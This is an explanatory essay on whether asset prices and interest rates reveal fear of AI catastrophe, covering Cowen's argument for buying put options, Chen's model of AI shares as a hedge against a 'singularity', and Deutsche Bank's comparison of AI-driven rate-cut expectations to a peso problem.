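Cowen has long argued that people who fear an AI catastrophe should short the market in some form, or bet that prices will fall. He takes their failure to do so as a sign that they are less worried than they claim. He repeated the argument in August 2026 in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics*, in reply to the journalist Tom Chivers. Chivers had written that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea, and sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone, which would make shorting pointless.

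Cowen's answer is to keep one's shares and spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options that pay only if the market falls a long way. Many of the bad scenarios, he writes, include a period of panic in which the owner could sell the options well before everyone dies. If markets price distant risks badly, there is more reason to buy the options. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that the only possible outcomes are a boom and sudden death.

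The cost is a bigger problem than Cowen acknowledges. Suppose a year's worth of options costs $5,000 and pays $100,000 in a crash, and ordinary crashes of that size happen once in 50 years. The options then pay out $2,000 a year on average, and the other $3,000 is a risk premium. Someone who also sees a 10 percent chance of an AI-related crash over the next 20 years adds about 0.5 percentage points to the yearly probability, which raises the average payout to $2,500, half of what the options cost. For that person, the options are worth buying only if a dollar in the crash is worth at least twice as much as usual, compared with two and a half times for someone who has no fear of AI.

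A worried person and an unworried one could easily make the same choice, so declining the options is weak evidence about what someone believes. Cowen's argument works much better against people who expect a disaster within a few years and think they will see it coming. At a 5 percent yearly chance of an AI-related crash, the options return an average of $7,000 a year for a $5,000 premium. But a buyer who is right about the crash and 20 years early will have spent $100,000 on premiums, as much as the options eventually pay.

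Put options also pay only if share prices fall. AI companies could be extremely profitable while their systems become more dangerous, so share prices might keep rising until it was too late to collect on the options.

### A disaster that raises share prices

Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) presents a model in which some shares gain value because investors fear AI. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface himself and says in it that AI agents generated the rest from his outline and a set of tests. He also warns that one proposition, about whether households would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The results on share prices don't depend on it.

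In the model, a typical household owns public shares and earns wages, but can't buy the private stakes held by a group of AI owners. Each year there is a small chance of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. In Chen's calibration, a singularity raises total consumption by half but halves the household's share, so the household consumes 25 percent less. With γ = 4, a dollar becomes 3.2 times as valuable to it.

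Public AI companies pay 15 percent of all dividends at first and 32 percent after one singularity. Since total dividends also rise by half, dividends on AI shares become 3.2 times as large, while those on other shares grow by only 20 percent. AI shares therefore pay the most when the household most needs the money, so it will pay extra for them as insurance.

Without any chance of a singularity, both kinds of share cost about 9.5 times their dividends. With a 1 percent chance each year and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost about 27 times their dividends and other shares about 13 times. The threat makes the household worse off on average, yet it raises both prices. If half of all singularities ended in extinction, the figures would drop to about 14 and 10, because shares can't insure the household against extinction.

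Someone who fears losing their income to AI may be better off hedging by buying AI shares than by shorting the market. But a researcher can't infer that fear from high AI share prices, because optimism about profits would also raise them. How much this hedging adds to share prices also depends on assumptions that researchers can't yet check against data, such as how much the household would lose. If households could buy the private stakes, they could insure themselves fully, and most of the extra value would disappear.

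### Deutsche Bank's peso problem

Fear of a less extreme AI outcome may already have affected short-term interest rates. In March 2026, Deutsche Bank strategists including Matthew Raskin wrote that investors expected more Federal Reserve rate cuts than the economy seemed to justify. GMT8 Press' *Deutsche Bank says AI concerns are comparable to the "peso problem"* (2026) reports that they compared this to a peso problem. Investors feared that AI would destroy jobs and force the Federal Reserve to cut rates, and they priced in that possibility even though it might never happen.

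Raskin said in May that markets had earlier priced in two to three quarter-point cuts by mid-2027. If the Federal Reserve would cut rates by 3 percentage points in an AI-driven slump and otherwise leave them alone, two and a half cuts imply a 21 percent chance of a slump. As with the peso, the true probability could be lower if part of the price was a risk premium.

By late May, markets were pricing in about 0.35 percentage points of rate increases instead, and by September the Federal Reserve had begun raising rates, according to Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Fixed Income* (2026). Anyone who had bet against the cuts made money, as buyers of peso futures did before August 1976, but the fear could still have been reasonable.

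It is also unclear how much of the expected easing was due to AI. Luzzetti, the bank's chief US economist, said markets had earlier expected a cut at the Federal Reserve's June meeting, when it would have a new chair. He and Raskin attributed the reversal to higher inflation and a steadier job market, during a period that coincided with the conflict in Iran, and did not mention any change in fears about AI. If investors do fear an AI slump, that fear lowers interest rates, which would help to hide any fear of extinction.
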